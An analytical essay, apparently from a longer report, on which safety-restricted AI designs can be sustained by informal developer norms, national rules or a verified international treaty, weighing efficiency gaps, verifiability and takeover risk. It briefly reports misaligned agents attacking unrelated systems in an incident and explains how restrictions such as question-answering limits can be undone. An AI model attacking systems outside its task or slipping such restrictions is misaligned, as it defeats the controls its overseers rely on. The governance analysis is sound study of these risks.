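Towns in the US have voted against data centres, though they may lose tax revenue and construction jobs as a result. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures in 10 states in November, and voters sided against the industry in almost all of them. But opponents mostly worried about electricity bills and water and air pollution, not about losing control of AI. A company that cannot build in one town can also look for another.

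## Which restricted designs survive under which degree of coordination

A restricted design stays in use only if the people who could abandon it keep choosing not to. The more capability they give up by keeping it, the more coordination this takes. The norms that AI companies already share could be enough to keep some designs in use, while others would need a treaty with inspectors.

### Christiano's two thresholds

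Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems but a poor chance of handling a tenfold one. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* therefore argues that improving a safe design is valuable to the extent it raises the chance that society can cope with the remaining gap. Suppose that chance is 3% when safe systems are 1% as efficient as unsafe ones, 10% when they are 10% as efficient, and 85% when they are 90% as efficient. Raising efficiency from 1% to 10% then adds seven percentage points to the chance, while raising it from 10% to 90% adds 75. Christiano sees little need to pursue the last 10% of efficiency.

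Christiano thinks small efficiency gaps between safe and unsafe systems are manageable, partly because researchers prefer projects that help people and partly because governments can close such gaps without a treaty. If unsafe systems are only modestly more efficient, the places where AI development is most efficient can act alone, and their rules need only make unsafe projects slightly harder. With a tenfold gap, almost no one could be allowed to defect. Christiano would be surprised if governments managed to block systems many times more efficient than the safe ones, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

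These thresholds are judgements, and the range between them is wide. A safe system that costs two or three times as much as an unsafe one falls in that range, and several restricted designs may well fall there.

Christiano makes an exception for a single project that is far ahead while AI progresses extremely fast. In his scenario of a one-week takeover, a safe system would need ten weeks at 10% efficiency and 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years, at 0.001%. Someone who expects such a takeoff should therefore care most about raising efficiency from 0.001% to 10%, because that may be all the project needs. Raising it further to 90% would save only about nine more weeks.

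Christiano doubts that a takeover by an early AI project is feasible or desirable. The exception depends as much on speed as on the lead. A project with a lead of a few months could take ten weeks instead of one week, but not ten years instead of one year.

### Informal norms among developers

Norms without penalties can probably keep a restricted design in use if it is up to about 10% less capable than the alternatives, and the limit is lower where customers can easily switch. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and became more widely used. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the result.

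The amount companies voluntarily gave up in 2026 is roughly in line with Christiano's lower threshold. A true six-week setback is equivalent to a price gap of about 30% if the price of a given task falls tenfold a year, or about 8% if it only halves. But Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay set the company back by two or three days, which is equivalent to less than 2% even at the faster rate. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead applies to only part of its work.

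Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits add up to at most 12 weeks. He compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

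Norms have also done little to limit autonomy. The White House accord sets no limit on it, and Basu reports that OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant, on the day the accord was signed.

Informal pressure can also favour the wrong safeguards. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes developers who share their critics' concerns from those only responding to pressure. Developers who share the concerns look for the most safety for a given loss of usefulness, while those responding to pressure look for whatever satisfies the critics, who may be employees with no considered view of the risk.

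Informal norms are enough to keep AI reasoning readable as long as doing so sacrifices little capability. They are also enough to sustain limits on an agent's access to data and tools, and the use of task-directed AI for routine work. Question-answering systems survive wherever customers only want answers, but norms alone will not stop companies from selling agents to customers who want the work done for them.

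### Binding national rules

A law can sustain a larger gap because it imposes the same loss on every company in the country. The main limit is then the country's lead over foreign rivals. Under the earlier conversion between prices and delays, a country with a six-month lead can keep its safe systems ahead of foreign ones until they cost about 3.2 times as much as unrestricted systems if prices fall tenfold a year, or about 1.4 times as much if prices halve each year. A tenfold gap would require a one-year lead at the faster rate and a lead of more than three years at the slower one. These figures assume that the lead does not shrink.

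Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that national rules would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They describe four kinds of rule, which they would mostly introduce in this order:

- a temporary halt to improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies publish (perhaps 25%)
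- a ban on using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends
- a limit on the risk a company may impose, which independent assessors would measure

They would choose between the minimum shares and the ban on using new models, but regard a risk limit, such as 1% existential risk a month, as the best rule if a government can make it work. This limit would give companies a reason to agree on AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient, because using them would lower each company's measured risk. A national law could then keep these methods in use among domestic companies despite the tenfold gap in efficiency, though it would still leave those companies exposed to foreign competition.

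Redwood Research doubts that governments will pass an accurate version of this law. It expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year. A government that believed this would take much more drastic action than setting a threshold, so if a company passes its risk assessment, the assessment probably understated the risk. This objection applies to the example above, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. Lifland and colleagues themselves warn that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the rule vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

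A cap on research is easier to apply. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking how they divide it. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay explosive AI self-improvement by about a year. That delay is twice the American lead in the estimate used above, so the cap would be risky unless China also slowed down.

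National rules could sustain limits on long-term planning and a requirement to keep AI reasoning readable even after this starts to reduce capability. They could also sustain narrow services and task-directed AI in fields with little foreign competition, such as hospitals and public administration. They would probably not be enough to sustain giving up general agents altogether, because a foreign developer who kept them would gain most in software and AI research, where doing without them sacrifices the most.

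### A verified international agreement

If the United States and China both accept a limit, and inspectors can find large violations, the group could tolerate a tenfold gap for some years, depending on how much cheating the inspectors miss. In the earlier example, unsafe investors with a tenfold advantage go from 1% of all resources to between 2% and 6% in three years, and to between 17% and 80% in ten. An imperfect agreement could therefore allow for a very inefficient design for a short time, but the same undetected cheating would eventually ruin a longer agreement. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is likewise more confident in a few years of verified restraint than in decades of it.

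The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a longer agreement in detail. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side also deliberately leaves its computing facilities open to destruction by the other, so that neither can gain by breaking the deal. Public research removes the problem of leaks to rivals, but the leading country has to give up its technical secrets.

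People in this scenario still get a great deal from AI. Rodriguez and Cox say in a video about it that economic growth would roughly double every year. If that is even partly right, a group that gives up the most advanced systems would keep most of what it could use in the near term.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call their scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that they give it only a 3% to 15% chance. They think the most likely course is one they call Plan D, with a 25% to 50% chance. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) uses that name for a small team working on safety inside a company, with little support and limited computing power.

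Of the three arrangements, only a verified agreement could sustain Aguirre's ban on combining autonomy, generality and high capability. If Scientist AI or question-answering systems turn out to lose a lot of capability, only a verified agreement could make them the most powerful AI in general use.

### What matters besides the size of the gap

Two designs with the same efficiency gap can need very different amounts of coordination, partly because some restrictions are much easier to undo. A programmer can turn a question-answering system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer and reports the result back. The conversion takes hours, though the system may make a poor agent if its builders didn't train it to act. Turning a model that has learned only about proteins into a general agent would mean training a new model. An inspector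 who visits once a month might catch the training, but would probably miss an agent program that ran for a weekend.

Outsiders must also be able to see the restriction. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that rival states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat, and suggest that the United States could lower this danger by demonstrating restraint. A country that restricts its systems in secret might avoid an accident, but its rivals would have no reason to feel safer or to slow down.

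For this reason, the safe design that gives up the least capability may not be the best for an agreement. Redwood Research points out that how easily others can verify a measure may affect its political chances more than how burdensome it is. An auditor can check how much computing power goes to research, as Larsen and Dean propose, without knowing anything about a model's goals. A short planning horizon is harder to confirm, because the auditor would have to examine how the developer trained the model. A group might sensibly choose a design that is easy to inspect, even if it gives up 50% of capability and a design that is harder to inspect would give up only 20%.

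The loss can also grow. If a design has a 10% gap this year and the gap doubles annually, it reaches 80% after three years and passes tenfold after about six and a half. Informal norms might be enough at first, but the group would need a law within a few years and a treaty soon after. Cotton-Barratt's curves of safety cost against capability show when a group will need stronger coordination, which a single percentage cannot. Designs that rely on human approval are the clearest case of a growing loss, because Christiano concludes that in the long run an efficient system must need almost no human labour.

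Finally, restricted systems may have to defend the group against unrestricted ones outside it. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A group can partly make up for weak systems with more hardware. If it has 90% of the world's computing power and its systems are 10% as efficient as the outsiders', it can do 9 units of work for every 10 that outsiders do. If it has 99%, it can do almost ten times as much work as they do.

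Extra hardware does not help a system that has to wait for permission while an attack unfolds in seconds, so the group would need some defensive systems that act on their own. Aguirre's rule would allow these if they were narrow, but a rule that AI may only answer questions would not.

The table applies these considerations to each design. The last column is a rough judgement that also takes account of the likely losses.

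| Design | How easily a member could undo it | Whether outsiders could check it | Weakest coordination likely to sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | By retraining the model | Yes, with access to the model and its training | Informal norms, then national rules if the loss grows |
| Task-directed AI | Easily, by giving it broader tasks | Partly, from records of its work | Informal norms for routine work, an international agreement for breakthroughs |
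| No powerful long-term planners | By retraining, or by linking many short tasks | Only with access to training | National rules, then an international agreement as the loss grows |
| Many narrow services | Easily if the models are general, slowly if they are truly narrow | Partly, by testing what each can do | National rules |
| No combination of autonomy, generality and high capability | Quickly if only autonomy is missing, slowly if generality is | Partly, by testing and by monitoring use | An international agreement |
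| Question answering only | Very easily, with a loop | Poorly, because the same model can run either way | Informal norms where answers are enough, an international agreement elsewhere |
| Scientist AI, Predictor alone | Fairly easily, by building an agent around it | Only with access to training | An international agreement, unless the loss proves small |

### Using the costly system only for dangerous tasks

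A group needs less coordination if it can reduce the loss it has to carry. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests keeping expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a share *s* of the work uses a system that costs *m* times as much, total costs rise by

*s* × (*m* − 1)

A restricted design that costs 100 times as much on 0.1% of tasks adds about 10% to the overall cost, as does one that costs ten times as much on slightly more than 1% of tasks. In either case, informal norms could be enough to sustain a design that seemed to need a treaty.

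Most employees cannot use their company's bank account directly, so they send requests to the few who can. Developers could likewise arrange their work so that only a small, closely checked part can do serious damage. The essay suggests frontier model development as one possible task for the safer systems.

The saving shrinks quickly as the share of dangerous tasks grows. If 10% of tasks need the system that costs 100 times as much, total costs rise almost elevenfold. This would affect an AI company more than most, because research on new models is a large part of its work. The sorting also has to be accurate. If it misses one dangerous task in 20, some of the danger remains however safe the expensive system is. Sending more borderline tasks to that system would catch more dangerous ones, but it would also raise the cost.

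The essay says that the loss of capability couldn't be confined to a few tasks if risk were spread widely across tasks, but considers such a spread unlikely. That is reasonable for misuse, since a request for help with a virus looks different from a request for a recipe. Loss of control is harder to confine, because a misaligned agent could attack unrelated systems during work that looked harmless, much as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Systems used for apparently low-risk tasks would therefore still need limits on what they can reach.

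### Restricted systems for safety research

Restricted systems could also do the research that makes stronger systems safe. Leike argues that performance losses matter less for AI systems that study alignment, because they don't compete for customers. He thinks developers should share this research freely, since everyone benefits if AI is better aligned.

How large a loss they can accept depends on the kind of work. If each new generation of AI needs its own safety research, they have to pay for it every time. In the earlier example, where this research would take 1% of a new model's budget, they could accept a tenfold loss, which would raise the share to 10%. With a system that is a hundred times more expensive, the research would cost as much as the model itself, and few companies would pay that unless forced to.

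If researchers could instead find one solution that worked for all later systems, they would pay only once. Suppose finding it would cost $1 billion with unrestricted AI, and humanity could raise $200 billion. A hundredfold loss would raise the cost to $100 billion, which would still be affordable. In Leike's account, the loss determines the outcome only if the original cost is already close to the most that people could raise.

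The weakness of this approach is that extra money can't always speed up research. It can pay for many experiments at once, but some have to wait for the results of others. If a restricted system took ten times as long to finish a three-month project, it would need two and a half years, and by then the models it was studying might be several generations out of date. Leike accepts that if safety research fell behind, developers would have to slow or pause AI, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem.

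A restricted system also has to be good enough at safety research. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to do alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI itself. A question-answering system could propose experiments and check arguments, and safety research is one of the intended uses of Scientist AI. But neither could run a long series of experiments without people or a scaffold, and both would still use computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers. Using restricted systems for safety research is therefore most promising where a modest amount of good advice would save human researchers a lot of work.

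### Accepting the loss for a limited time

A group could also use restricted systems only until safe systems become nearly as efficient as unsafe ones. Suppose safe systems cost ten times as much at first, and research halves that ratio every year. After about 3.2 years, safe systems would cost only 10% more. If research reduces the ratio by only a fifth each year, reaching that point takes almost ten years.

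Greenblatt estimates that strong international cooperation could give about ten years for safety work, and determined action by the US government one to three. A leading company relying on its own lead might have two to nine months. In the example, only international cooperation gives enough time at either rate of progress, although three years of government action would almost be enough at the faster rate.

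The group also has to decide when to pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a company with a limited lead, which could pause before it builds systems it might be unable to control, or continue until its AI is just capable enough to take over the safety work. Pausing later leaves more time to make that handover safe, but the company may lose control of its systems before then. The roadmap tentatively favours accepting some early risk when the lead is short, because the company would otherwise run out of time at the handover.

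This approach fails if the gap doesn't close, and members cannot know in advance whether it will. As the deadline nears, each member has more reason to prepare for a renewed race, which could speed up work on unsafe systems just as safe ones were catching up. Larsen and Dean expect the year gained from their proposal to be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to negotiate a more durable agreement.
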